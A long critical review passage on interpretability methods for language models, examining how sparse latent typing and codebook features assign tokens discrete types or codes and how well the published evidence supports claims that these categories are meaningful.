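The sparsity and diversity losses use the classifier's probabilities without the noise or the temperature. The masked-word loss needs a separate run of the encoder, so Ren and Zhang put each sentence through BERT twice, once with words masked and once complete. They apply the typing and the reconstruction only to the complete version, because otherwise the decoder would have to rebuild words that the encoder never received.

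The code differs from the paper's sparsity formula by averaging over all the tokens in a batch instead of one sentence at a time. A sentence with many names can therefore keep more of its tokens if the other sentences in the batch keep fewer.

Ren and colleagues describe the diversity loss as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, with the uniform distribution as the target. That divergence would be log 64 + sum of p̄(v) log p̄(v). The printed formula omits the constant log 64, leaving the negative entropy, and divides it by 64. The resulting loss is 0 if all tokens have one type and −(log 64)/64, or about −0.065, if the types are equally common. Multiplying by γ reduces this range to 0.0065.

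Raising the average probability of type 0 from 30% to 40% lowers the weighted sparsity loss by 0.014, more than twice the maximum contribution of the diversity loss as printed.

The released code uses something stronger. Ren and Zhang compute the diversity loss as

(64 − perplexity) / 64

where perplexity is roughly the number of types in effective use. Braun (2022), in *Source code for speechbrain.nnet.quantisers*, a published copy of a similar typing module, computes it as the exponential of the entropy of the average probabilities. This loss runs from 0, for perfectly even use, to 0.984 when one type takes everything. With the same weight of 0.1, which Ren and colleagues also give in the training command that accompanies the code, it covers a range about 15 times as wide as the printed formula.

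The same mismatch appears in wav2vec 2.0. Baevski and colleagues print the same kind of scaled negative entropy, also with a weight of 0.1, but add in a footnote that their implementation uses perplexity, "which is equivalent". The two versions are equivalent in that both are lowest when types are used evenly, but they can fall at different rates as entropy rises. The rates are about the same when one type is used for nearly everything, but the perplexity version falls about 64 times as fast when use is almost even.

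Some recent work still pairs Gumbel-softmax with a diversity loss of this kind. For example, *Towards Leveraging Sequential Structure in Animal Vocalizations* (2025) adds a perplexity-based loss to prevent codebook collapse, but keeps the temperature fixed at 1.

### Sparsity against diversity in three tokens

Suppose the classifier has only three types, 0, 1 and 2, and for each token it gives one type a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each. If the 80% goes to type 1 for "star", type 0 for "with" and type 2 for "telescope", the average probability of type 0 is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3, or a third, and the same is true of the other two types. The sparsity loss is then −log(1/3) = 1.10, and the code's version of the diversity loss is (3 − 3)/3 = 0, the best possible value.

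Here are the same sums for other choices. The last two columns add the weighted sparsity and diversity losses, for a sparsity weight of 0.05 and of 0.07:

| Tokens kept | Sparsity | Diversity | Total at 0.05 | Total at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| star (1), with (1), telescope (2) | 2.30 | 0.16 | 0.132 | 0.178 |
| star (1), telescope (2) | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| star (1) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
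| none | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.048 | 0.052 |

Each token that the model hides lowers the sparsity loss. The diversity loss is lowest when type 0 has the same share as every other type, so from the second row down, hiding more tokens raises it. The best compromise is to keep one token at a weight of 0.05 and none at 0.07.

Only the reconstruction loss affects which tokens the model keeps. The other two losses would be the same if the model kept "with" and hid "telescope" instead of the reverse. The reconstruction loss would be higher, because a decoder can often predict "with" from the surrounding words but can rarely predict "telescope".

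### What each loss does to one sentence

Ren and colleagues did the main training on 108,693 Voice of America news articles from 2006 to 2017. They started from the pretrained BERT model and trained for another 100,000 steps in batches of 32, which took about 12 hours on four graphics processors. They then repeated the training without the sparsity loss or without the diversity loss, and gave each version the sentence that begins "She was murdered in her New York office", which has 26 tokens, counting punctuation and the markers at each end.

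| Sparsity weight | Diversity weight | Tokens kept | Types used for them | Rebuilt sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 14 | 14 | nearly correct |
| 0 | 0.1 | 25 | 21 | correct |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | none | "the u. s. military chief said." |
| 0 | 0 | 26 | 3 | correct |

Without the sparsity loss, the model dropped only the closing marker and kept even the comma and the full stop, but it still assigned varied types. Without either loss, it kept every token and assigned type 4 to all the words and punctuation, using other types only for the two markers. The types had collapsed despite the reconstruction loss.

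When only the diversity loss was removed, the model hid every token. Type 0, which marks hidden tokens, is one of the 64 types, so perfectly even use would give it only 1.6% of the tokens. The diversity loss therefore discourages hiding tokens as well as favouring varied types. Without it, the reconstruction loss, weighted at 0.05, was too weak to make the model keep any tokens.

Raising the sparsity weight from 0.05 to 0.07 also emptied the selection. It may seem odd that such a small change could do this, but a rough calculation with the code's losses suggests why. Suppose type 0 takes some share of the tokens and the other 63 types divide the rest evenly. Leaving reconstruction aside, the weighted sparsity and diversity losses add up to:

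| Share of type 0 | Total at 0.05 | Total at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| 30% | 0.108 | 0.132 |
| 50% | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| 70% | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| 90% | 0.102 | 0.104 |
| 100% | 0.098 | 0.098 |

At a weight of 0.05, the total has a shallow dip where type 0's share is around 28%. Training starts with randomly set types, so type 0 probably begins with a small share, and the model can settle in the dip as that share grows. At 0.07 the total has no dip and keeps falling until the share reaches 100%. The dip disappears at a weight of about 0.055, though the reconstruction loss, which also penalizes hiding tokens, probably pushes that point somewhat higher.

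The calculation is approximate, and in a sample of 100 sentences the share of type 0 was actually about 38%. But the calculation does fit the sharp change that Ren and colleagues found. It also means that the number of "keywords" in a sentence depends heavily on the balance between two weights, and much less on how many of its words are important. With the diversity formula as printed, there would be no dip at either weight.

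### Training from scratch

Ren and colleagues also trained a model from scratch, using the architecture of RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT with hidden states of 1,024 numbers. They trained it on the same news articles for 300,000 steps. They again used 64 types and a diversity weight of 0.1, but set the reconstruction weight to 1.3 and the sparsity weight to 0.2, a ratio of 6.5 to 1. In the run that started from BERT, these two weights were equal.

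On the same sentence, this model kept 19 tokens at a sparsity weight of 0.2, 14 at 0.3 and 9 at 0.4. The decline is much more gradual than in the run from BERT, as one would expect with a stronger reconstruction loss holding tokens in place. (The counts are not directly comparable, since this model splits "Waitress" and "Sundance" into two tokens each.)

The model trained from BERT produced a better reconstruction from 14 tokens than the other model did from 19. The other model's decoder wrote "She said murdered of her New York office" and turned "Waitress" into "wanderingress". Pre-training probably explains the difference, because BERT had learned from far more text than these news articles.

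The types look more orderly, though only one sentence shows this, which is very little evidence. At 0.2, the model gave type 10 to both pieces of the film title "Waitress" and to every piece of "Sundance Film Festival". The model trained from BERT had put "Sundance", "film" and "festival" in three different types.

### The token's own vector reaches the decoder

In many models with discrete latent variables, such as the VQ-VAE, the decoder receives only the latent variable, which must therefore contain all the information the decoder needs. In sparse latent typing, the decoder also receives the token's hidden state. Ren and colleagues included this "shortcut" deliberately, and they describe the type as an auxiliary representation that the model learns alongside the token's own.

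The shortcut makes sense because a decoder given only the types would have little chance of rebuilding the sentence. A choice among 64 types carries at most 6 bits of information, while picking out one entry in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 takes nearly 15, so the decoder could not tell "Sundance" from hundreds of other words.

The drawback is that the type need not carry any meaning. In the run without the sparsity and diversity losses, all the words had type 4, and the decoder still rebuilt the sentence perfectly. The types carried no information about the words, so the decoder must have gotten all of it from the hidden states. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence that the model kept enough tokens, but not that it typed them sensibly.

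Information about hidden tokens can also reach the decoder. BERT mixes information between neighbouring tokens, so the hidden state for "days" may contain a good deal about the "after" that follows it. In the main run, the model gave "after" the zero type, but the decoder still put it back in the right place. The decoder may have guessed the word from the grammar or found traces of it in the neighbouring hidden states, and the reconstruction does not show which.

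Nothing in the total loss directly rewards consistent types either. Stratos's mutual-information objective for parts of speech penalised arbitrary tags because the tag had to be predictable from the context. In sparse latent typing, any even spread of types satisfies the diversity loss, and the decoder can work from the hidden states alone. When Ren and colleagues ran the main model on a definition of natural language processing, "language" appeared three times among the keywords and got types 24, 21 and 10. The contexts differed ("natural language processing", "human language" and "natural language data"), so the types could be tracking a real distinction, but the losses would also permit three types with no meaning.

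## What the evidence for sparse latent typing shows

Ren and colleagues conclude that their model learns interpretable types without any outside knowledge. Their direct evidence is a plot of the hidden states and two tables of the most common tokens in each type. They also report that the trained encoder is better at finding names and events in text. This result is more substantial, but it gives little evidence about whether the types are interpretable.

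### The plot

Ren and colleagues plotted the hidden states of 30,792 tokens from 1,000 news sentences, colouring each token by its type. They used t-SNE, which arranges vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to be close together. After 300,000 steps of training from scratch, the tokens form clusters of matching colour. The model that started from BERT shows a similar trend.

A t-SNE plot can show clusters that aren't in the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example where the plot shows two obvious clusters even though the original points are all nearly the same distance apart.

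The matching colours are even weaker evidence, because the model computes each token's type from the same hidden state that the plot displays. Its classifier divides the space of hidden states into 64 regions with flat boundaries, so tokens with similar hidden states usually get the same type. A classifier with random weights would also give many neighbours the same colour. Even a real cluster might contain only repetitions of one word.

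### How many words are behind the tables

To show what the types contain, Ren and colleagues ran the model on 100 random sentences from the training articles. They list the ten commonest types and the five commonest tokens in each, but give only percentages. The counts can be worked out from the marker that BERT puts at the start of every sentence, which this model always assigns to type 0:

- 100 opening markers make up 8.2% of type 0, so type 0 has about 100 / 0.082 = 1,220 tokens.
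- Type 0 makes up 37.86% of the sample, so the sample has about 1,220 / 0.3786 = 3,220 tokens.

The sentences in the plot average 31 tokens each, which would give a similar total of about 3,100. The table below shows approximate counts, converted from percentages, for the model that started from BERT. ## marks a piece that continues a word.

| Type | Tokens | Five commonest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,220 | comma (149), the (148), full stop (141), opening marker (100), closing marker (100) |
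| 61 | 123 | ##ta (3), abdullah (3), kabul (3), afghan (3), ##hi (2) |
| 48 | 106 | identified (3), told (3), apostrophe (2), ##j (2), calls (2) |
| 50 | 91 | two forms of quotation mark (5 and 4), mm (5), which (3), we (2) |
| 20 | 74 | but (6), abortion (6), quotation mark (4), that (3), dr (3) |
| 53 | 73 | carrier, ka, fraud, claims, harder (2 each) |
| 8 | 65 | also (3), 2017, among, commission, department (2 each) |
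| 38 | 59 | never, story, afghanistan, could, rate (2 each) |
| 62 | 58 | abdullah (3), indigo (2), allegations (2), graduating (1), innovative (1) |
| 29 | 57 | low (3), cost (3), me (3), may (2), gee (2) |

Good evidence supports Ren and colleagues' claim that type 0 mostly contains tokens with little meaning. Five such tokens account for about half of the 1,220 tokens assigned to it, and the same five are the most common type 0 tokens in the model trained from scratch. Both models therefore learned to leave out punctuation and "the".

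The other claims depend on very few words. Ren and colleagues say that type 61 "seems more correlated with the physical locations". "Kabul" and "Afghan" fit that description, but they account for only six of the type's 123 tokens. "Abdullah" is normally a person's name, and the other two entries are fragments. The table gives no information about the remaining 109 tokens. "Abdullah" also appears equally often in type 62, and "Afghanistan" is in type 38.

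The paper also gives the types for a handful of complete sentences, which allows a small further test. The sentences mention New York, South Roxana and Illinois, but none of the tokens in those names has type 61. The tokens with type 61 are "office" (which is a place), "computers", and the second halves of "subfield" and "shortcut".

Ren and colleagues describe type 50 as mostly functional words. Its top five tokens include "which" and "we", but quotation marks and "mm" (probably part of "MMR", the vaccine) are more common. Type 48, which they don't mention, may be easier to interpret. Among its top tokens, "identified", "told" and perhaps "calls" are verbs. So are four of the nine tokens with this type in the printed sentences ("attacking", "contain", "provides" and "access"), but the other five include "year" and two pieces of "Roxana". A pattern like this is easy to find by looking through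 enough types, so it would need testing on new sentences.

Besides type 0, the table lists nine types, which cover only about 35% of the tokens the model kept. It omits the other 54 types.

### The model trained from scratch

Ren and colleagues think the types are more interpretable when the model learns them from scratch. The same calculation gives about 3,180 tokens for this model's table. Its "location" type, type 46, has about 88 tokens. The most common are "Abdullah" (5), "Ge", "Jones", "measles" and "Minnesota" (2 each), and only "Minnesota" is a place.

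They also single out type 16 as relating to the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. "MMR" and "autism" each appear three times among its about 163 tokens, but so do "eta" and "parallel". "Measles" is in the "location" type and "vaccine" is in type 45, so this subject's vocabulary is spread over at least three types.

Type 10 is not a type for film names, although it covered both "Waitress" and "Sundance Film Festival" in the sentence about the murdered film-maker. Its most common tokens in the table are "abortion" (5), "cost" (4), "Indigo" (3), "eta" (3) and "innovative" (2). The grouping also disappeared when Ren and colleagues trained the model with a sparsity weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2. "Film" and "Festival" then shared a type with "murdered", and both pieces of "Sundance" shared another with "learning" and "accepted".

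This model does have one fairly convincing type, type 61 (type numbers don't carry over between models). Its five most common tokens are the grammatical words "that", "was", "a", "has" and "would", which together account for about 24 of the type's 102 tokens.

The samples may be even less informative than their size suggests. "Abdullah", "Indigo", "abortion" and "innovative" appear in both tables, which suggests that Ren and colleagues used the same 100 sentences for both models. Several of these sentences probably came from the same few stories, because "abortion" appears at least six times, which would be surprising in 100 sentences drawn independently from more than 100,000 articles. If so, three uses of "Kabul" in one type may only mean that the model treats the same word in the same story consistently. Evidence for a location type would be a type that groups many different place names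 from unrelated stories.

### When the same word changes type

One of the printed sentences contains the word "latent" twice, first in "sparse latent typing" and then in "latent types". BERT splits the word into "late" and "##nt". The model gives these pieces types 48 and 42 the first time, and 29 and 4 the second time, although the word means the same thing both times.

A word's type is supposed to depend on context, and some of the changes in the printed sentences look reasonable. In "as compact as", for example, the two uses of "as" have different grammatical roles, and they get types 49 and 58. Other words keep the same type, such as "token", which gets type 53 all three times it appears. But "computers" gets type 20 and then type 61 in a single sentence, although it refers to the same machines both times.

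The random noise can't explain these changes, because the model uses it only in training. The hidden state may have moved for a good reason, such as a change in the word's sense, or it may lie so close to a boundary that any small difference in context moves it across. Ren and colleagues report nothing that distinguishes between these explanations. One way to do so would be to check, in text annotated with word senses, whether a word's type changes more often when its sense changes.

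### Finding entities, events and relations

To test the encoder on other tasks, Ren and colleagues trained it further on labelled text, without the type classifier or the decoder. They used two collections, ACE-2005 and ERE, in which annotators have marked entities (such as people and places), the relations between them, the words that signal events, and the participants in those events. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds.

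| Task | BERT | BERT with extra training on news | The same, with typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE entities | 75.34 | 78.30 | 81.10 |
| ACE event words | 66.40 | 68.66 | 70.95 |
| ACE event participants | 44.90 | 48.53 | 50.87 |
| ACE relations | 41.35 | 51.72 | 52.80 |
| ERE entities | 79.39 | 79.54 | 87.13 |
| ERE event words | 55.58 | 55.39 | 55.76 |
| ERE event participants | 36.76 | 38.35 | 39.64 |
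| ERE relations | 31.05 | 33.78 | 37.12 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because those models trained on the same articles for the same number of steps. Typing improved all eight scores. However, the scores all depend on the same pre-trained encoder, so one lucky training run could have raised them all.

The largest gain by far, 7.59 points, is on ERE entities. Ren and colleagues attribute it to the model becoming more sensitive to important entities. That is plausible, but the gain on ACE entities is only 2.80 points, even though both collections use seven entity types. They did not repeat the ERE test with individual losses switched off, so it isn't clear which part of the objective produced the gain.

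On GLUE, a set of general language tests, the typed model averaged 83.0, against 82.6 for the untyped news-trained model and 83.3 for the original BERT. Ren and colleagues point out that GLUE relies heavily on the opening marker. That marker always gets type 0, so it receives little training from the typing objective. Oddly, the two news-trained models have identical scores on five of the eight tasks.

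### Where the few-shot gain comes from

The test of recognising new kinds of names comes from *Few-NERD* (2021), which has 66 detailed entity types in eight broad groups. In the harder version, INTRA, the broad groups in the test don't appear in training. A system might have to find organisations and locations after training on other groups, such as people and products. In the easier version, INTER, the detailed types are new but their broad groups do appear in training.

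Ren and colleagues replaced the BERT encoder in an existing method, CONTaiNER, with their own. The average score rose from 43.86 to 50.10 on INTRA and from 55.87 to 59.62 on INTER. Both gains are measured against plain BERT, so they combine the effect of typing with that of the extra news text.

The ablation separates the two for one setting of INTRA, with five kinds of name and one or two examples of each:

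| Encoder | F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 40.40 | |
| After news training, typing losses off | 46.10 | +5.70 |
| After news training, typing losses on | 47.20 | +1.10 |

Typing therefore accounts for about 16% of the gain. The other 84% may not all be due to the news articles, because Ren and colleagues seem to have taken the score for plain BERT from earlier work. Any difference in how the two groups ran the test would be part of the 5.70 points.

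A gain of 1.10 points could easily be chance. In the same setting, *Few-NERD* reports scores for three other methods with spreads of ±0.84 to ±0.91. If those are standard deviations and Ren and colleagues' results vary by a similar amount, two equally good encoders would differ by at least 1.10 points nearly 40% of the time. This estimate is rough because the methods are different. Ren and colleagues give a single score for each version, whereas *SpanProto* (2022), another paper that uses this benchmark, averages its results over five random starts and gives the standard deviations.

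The evidence that the reconstruction loss helps is somewhat better. The ablation covers eight combinations of losses, and the four with reconstruction (46.48 to 47.20) all scored higher than the four without it (45.72 to 46.10). If reconstruction made no difference, the four combinations with it would all score highest by chance about once in 70 times.

Ren and colleagues also describe their Few-NERD results as a new state of the art. That appears to be wrong for the INTRA setting, because the OpenCodePapers leaderboard *few shot ner on few nerd intra* lists a method that scored 49.48 in April 2022, six months before their paper appeared.

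### Useful types and readable types

The ERE result suggests that typing improves the encoder, but such an improvement wouldn't show that people can interpret the types. For each new task, a new classifier learns from labelled examples how to separate the hidden states. A type that mixed "Kabul" with "computers" wouldn't hurt performance as long as the hidden states for the two words remained distinguishable.

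The typing objective could also help in ways that have little to do with the types. To rebuild a sentence, the decoder needs hidden states that preserve the identity of the words, and preserving it may help the model find names. Learning which tokens to leave out could also help, whatever types the remaining tokens get.

The ablation includes the two models whose types collapsed on the sentence about the murdered film-maker. The model that gave every word the same type scored 46.48 on the few-shot test, and the model that hid every token scored 46.72, more than half of the way from 46.10 to 47.20. These differences are too small to rank the models, but they give no sign that an encoder needs meaningful types to get most of the benefit.

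If the types had matched nouns, verbs and adjectives perfectly, they would have been easy to interpret, but they might have added little to an encoder that already represented parts of speech well.

### The missing checks

Some of the missing checks would have taken little work. ACE, ERE and Few-NERD all come with human entity labels, so Ren and colleagues could have run their type classifier on the same text and measured how well its types matched those labels, using many-to-one accuracy or V-measure. They report no such score. They also did not ask people to name the types from a sample of tokens and then test whether other people could use those names to predict which new tokens belonged to each type.

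They also don't report training the same model several times. The numbers assigned to types would differ between runs, but one could still check whether pairs of tokens that share a type in one run also share one in another.

While the decoder is still attached, one could intervene on the types, for example by replacing the type vector for "Waitress" with that of the supposed location type and seeing whether the decoder writes a place name. If the rebuilt sentence stayed the same, the decoder would probably be relying on the hidden state rather than the type.

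Ren and colleagues released a trained model and a script that prints the types for any sentence, so other researchers could do most of this without training anything. No independent replication seems to have been published.

Ren reused part of the idea in *Sparse Modular Activation for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2023). In that model, each layer runs an attention module, a computationally intensive component that compares tokens with one another, for some tokens and skips it for others. This choice resembles the one between the zero type and all the others, but its purpose is to save computation. The model has no sparsity or diversity loss, and replacing its selection method with Gumbel-softmax brought no improvement. It also has no set of types to interpret, only a record of which tokens used the module, and the paper leaves studying what those tokens have in common to future work.

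## Codebook features and the test of changing a category

Ren and colleagues reported no test that changed a type inside the running model. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) ran this kind of test on their own categories in *Codebook Features*. They added codebooks to already trained language models, so that later layers had to work with discrete codes, and then swapped one code for another while a model was running.

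### Codebooks inside a trained model

Nearly all language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which collect information from other tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's hidden state. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of every attention head, every feedforward block, or both. The codebook replaces that output with the sum of the k codes most similar to it, out of 10,000 by default.

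Similarity means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Suppose the output is again (0.9, 0.3), with the same three codes as before, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and −0.89. With k = 1, the codebook passes on A. With k = 2, it passes on A + B = (1, 1), which is further from the original than A alone, because every chosen code counts in full. Training therefore has to find codes that work well when added together. The advantage is that a code is either on or off, so the model can't carry information in activations too weak to notice.

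The training loss has two parts:

total = next-word loss + reconstruction loss

The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the original output and the sum of the chosen codes. It updates only the codes and keeps them from growing ever longer, which cosine similarity does not prevent. The straight-through estimator lets gradients bypass the choice of codes. Training uses no sparsity loss, because k already limits how many codes are chosen, and no diversity loss, so many codes go unused.

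Some information still bypasses the codes. The codes replace what each component adds to the hidden state, but not the token's original vector. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the feedforward blocks also still add ordinary continuous vectors.

Tamkin and colleagues add codebooks to already trained models and then fine-tune them. The codes only have to fit representations that already work, whereas a model pre-trained with types from scratch has to form its representations and types together. On the largest model, fine-tuning gave a next-word accuracy of about 46%, against 38.5% when training began from random weights. This doesn't show that pre-training with codes would fail, because the fine-tuned model had already learned from a far larger collection of text.

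When Tamkin and colleagues froze the model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy was 31.2%. The rest of the network evidently has to adapt to the codes, so, as they acknowledge, anyone who reads the codes is interpreting a new network rather than the original.

### A language with a hundred known states

To test whether codes match real categories, Tamkin and colleagues generated a dataset with known categories from a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by set rules. Theirs had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state had ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. The model's input was only a run of digits, so the path 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, the model had to identify which digits belonged together, which state they named, and which states could follow.

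The network had four layers, each with four attention heads, and hidden states of 128 numbers. It had to represent more than 128 features. After the first digit of a new state, for example, it had to represent both that digit and the previous state, and there were 686 such combinations in addition to the 100 states. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which is called superposition, but this makes the individual neurons hard to read.

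Tamkin and colleagues analysed a version with k = 1 and codebooks on both the attention heads and the feedforward blocks. In the last three feedforward blocks, they found codes that activated on particular states, such as code 2543, which activated on the 0 of state 40. They treated each code as a detector for its state and measured its precision, the share of its activations in which the machine was in that state. For comparison, they searched for the neuron with the best precision, after setting each neuron's threshold so that it detected the same share of the state's occurrences as the code did. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons 70.5%.

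A single neuron is a rather weak baseline, since single neurons would be expected to do badly under superposition. A classifier using all 128 neurons would have been a harder test. The 97.1% figure also covers only the codes identified with states. Other codes were active on all the states that begin with the same digit, and some followed no pattern the researchers could find.

Several states sometimes shared a code, especially in later layers. In the last feedforward block, only 247 of the 10,000 codes were ever active, so the 786 states and combinations could not all have had their own. States that shared a code tended to have similar probabilities for the next digit, which makes sense because merging such states does little harm to a model's predictions. A code labeled "state 40" can therefore represent other states too.

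### Swapping one state for another

A code could be active in state 40 without affecting the model's predictions. Tamkin and colleagues therefore replaced the active codes with codes for another state, such as 18, and let the network compute the rest as usual. If the names were right, the model should then predict the successors of 18.

They measured how far the model's predictions were from those it makes for the other state, scaled this distance to be 1 before the swap, and averaged it over 500 random cases. Swapping the codes in the feedforward blocks moved the predictions most of the way to the other state. For the codes that stood for a state plus a digit, the new predictions were almost identical to the target.

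Changing a single feedforward block, or all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. So the experiment supports the claim that codes in several layers together represent the state, but not that code 2543 does so alone.

This is strong evidence because a specific result could be predicted from the names. A swap that only damaged the network would have made its output worse without producing the correct successors of a different state.

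### The cost of one code at a time

The codebooks also made the model worse at the task. The table shows how often each version moved to a permitted state when generating its own sequences. Random moves would reach a permitted state 10% of the time.

| Codebooks on | k | Valid moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 96.77 |
| attention heads | 1 | 96.39 |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks | 1 | 63.65 |
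| attention heads and feedforward blocks | 4 | 76.32 |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks | 16 | 91.53 |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks | 128 | 95.82 |

The precise codes and successful swaps come from the version that followed the rules in only 63.65% of its moves. The problem is less obvious from its loss, which was 1.269, compared with 1.179 without codebooks. Even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.15, because each move is a choice among ten equally likely successors, spread over two digits.

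Raising k almost removes the loss in performance, but it probably makes the codes harder to interpret. With k = 1, a feedforward block can output only 10,000 different vectors, so its choice carries about 14 bits, and swapping the code replaces its whole output. The version with k = 128 adds up 128 codes from a codebook of 20,000. That choice carries about 1,100 bits, or more than eight bits for each of the 128 numbers in the vector, so the codebook is hardly a bottleneck. The name of one code then describes only a small part of the block's output.

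When 128 codes are summed, the meaning of each may depend on which others are active, which would make the sum harder to read. Tamkin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network in which codes 1 and 2 together mean happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. They did not repeat the state-machine analysis on the versions with larger k, so it is unclear whether one model could have both the clear codes and the accuracy.

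Putting codebooks only on the attention heads barely reduces the model's performance, even with k = 1. But the swaps suggest that this model stores the state mainly in its feedforward blocks, which stay continuous in that version.

### Codes in models of real text

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned two English language models. The smaller had one layer and 21 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on simple children's stories. The larger had 24 layers and 410 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles.

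In the larger model, using eight active codes per attention head raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74 and lowered next-word accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had almost the same loss, 2.72, so the codebooks reduced performance about as much as replacing the model with one less than half its size. With 64 codes per head, the loss was 2.55.

The model has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and every head has its own codebook. The 384 codebooks hold 3.84 million codes in total. Eight codes are active in each codebook for every token, or 3,072 across the model, which is too many for anyone to explain a prediction by reading them all.

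The codebooks also roughly halved the larger model's text generation speed, even with a fast search method. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises the approach for this slowdown and for altering the standard architecture, and describes the evidence for interpretability as mainly qualitative. That description fits the work on English better than the state-machine experiment. Gao and colleagues add that it is still unclear how the approach behaves in larger models.

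Some codes have clear themes, such as months after a preposition, names beginning with B, and units of area. Others are harder to name because they are active near the relevant word rather than on it. One code in the children's story model seems to concern fighting, but it can be active on "the" and inactive on the "quarrel" next to it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. Listing the tokens assigned to a type is the usual way to interpret it, but the list would be misleading for such a code.

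They compared codes with neurons again, using text patterns to define the correct matches. For a code that seemed to respond to years beginning with 2, for example, they wrote a pattern that matches a 2 followed by three digits. On average, the codes were over 30% more precise than the best neurons. However, they had first picked codes that looked easy to interpret and then written patterns to fit them, which they acknowledge may favour the codes. The result shows that some codes are good detectors of simple features, but not how many.

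Most codes in the one-layer model were interpretable, but many in the larger model were not. *Codebook Features*, Stanford AI Lab's summary for general readers, leaves open whether people could make sense of these codes with more effort or whether the training method needs to improve.

### Steering the topic

Real text has no list of permitted successors, so Tamkin and colleagues tested whether codes could change the topic of what a model wrote. They looked for codes active on more than half the tokens in some passage, read other examples, and kept the codes that seemed to follow a topic. Then they activated those codes at every token while the model generated text.

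In each head with a code for the topic, they replaced either the least similar of the eight active codes with the topic code, or all eight with copies of it. The table shows the percentage of texts from the Wikipedia model that mentioned the topic.

| Topic | No change | One code per head | All eight codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
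| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the gains for films and songs from changing one code per head could easily be chance, but the gains from changing all eight are far too large to be chance. In the children's story model, changing one code per head was usually enough. Mentions of dragons rose from 2.5% to 65%, and mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. *Codebook Features* (2024), the published version of the paper, also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

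The scoring was crude because it counted any text containing the word "game" as being about video games, and that word would also appear in many texts about football. The examples do show a real change of subject, though. Given the opening "The war was fought", the steered model described "only the second game to deal with one-on-one battles". Tamkin and colleagues say the steered children's stories were often incoherent, but they don't report how much the steering reduced the quality of the text.

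### What a successful change leaves open

These experiments show that the codes affect the output, but not that every code has the right name. The state-machine swaps are better evidence for the names than topic steering.

If a code for ball games in general were named "football", activating it might still produce plenty of text about football. To catch the mistake, one would have to check whether the code also produced text about basketball, and whether removing it from a passage about football made the model change the subject. Tamkin and colleagues only added topic codes, and they compared the results with unsteered text. They don't report what happens when other codes replace all eight in the same heads, which would help separate the effect of a particular code from the effect of replacing all eight.

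The four topics in the table used 65 of the 3.84 million codes, though many of the rest probably never activate. The researchers chose codes that looked like topic codes, so the success of steering with them is very weak evidence about a code picked at random.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong description can pass ordinary checks. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". "2001" probably won't appear in a small random sample of text, so the description will look perfect. Finding the error requires deliberately testing examples that fit the description.

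Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. All 300 descriptions had scored highly on an automatic test. Only 64% of the examples that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted the description. They also copied a neuron's value from one input to another, much as Tamkin and colleagues swapped codes, and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied. Codes may well do better than neurons, but the same tests would apply to them.

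### Categories from a frozen model

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. It collects the model's hidden states at one layer, usually the last, and trains a separate network to assign each state to one of 400 codes and rebuild the states from the codes. The loss combines reconstruction with a commitment loss, as in the VQ-VAE. During training, the network samples from the five nearest codes, with closer codes more likely, so that more codes stay in use. The tokens that share a code form a "latent concept".

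The categories therefore describe the original model, at no cost to its performance. But the model never uses the codes, so there is nothing to swap while it runs. Yu and colleagues instead remove a code's direction from the vector that represents the whole sentence:

new vector = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

where h is the sentence vector and v is the code. If h is (3, 1) and v is (2, 0), the result is (0, 1). They then measure how much accuracy falls in a simple classifier trained on the original sentence vectors. A large fall suggests that the direction matters for the task, although this classifier is only a stand-in for the model.

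Yu and colleagues tested four language models on film reviews, toxic comments and news topics, for 12 combinations in all. Removing the new method's codes caused the largest fall in five of them. K-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each vector to the nearest of a set of averages, came first in the other seven. Yet in the published examples, the k-means clusters consist mostly of punctuation and function words. For a news story about Olympic swimming, the new method's category included "freestyle" and "Thorpe", while the k-means cluster had nothing to do with sport. Yu and colleagues suspect that k-means finds directions common to a great many vectors, so removing one disturbs almost any sentence. A category can therefore have a large effect when removed even if it means nothing to a reader.

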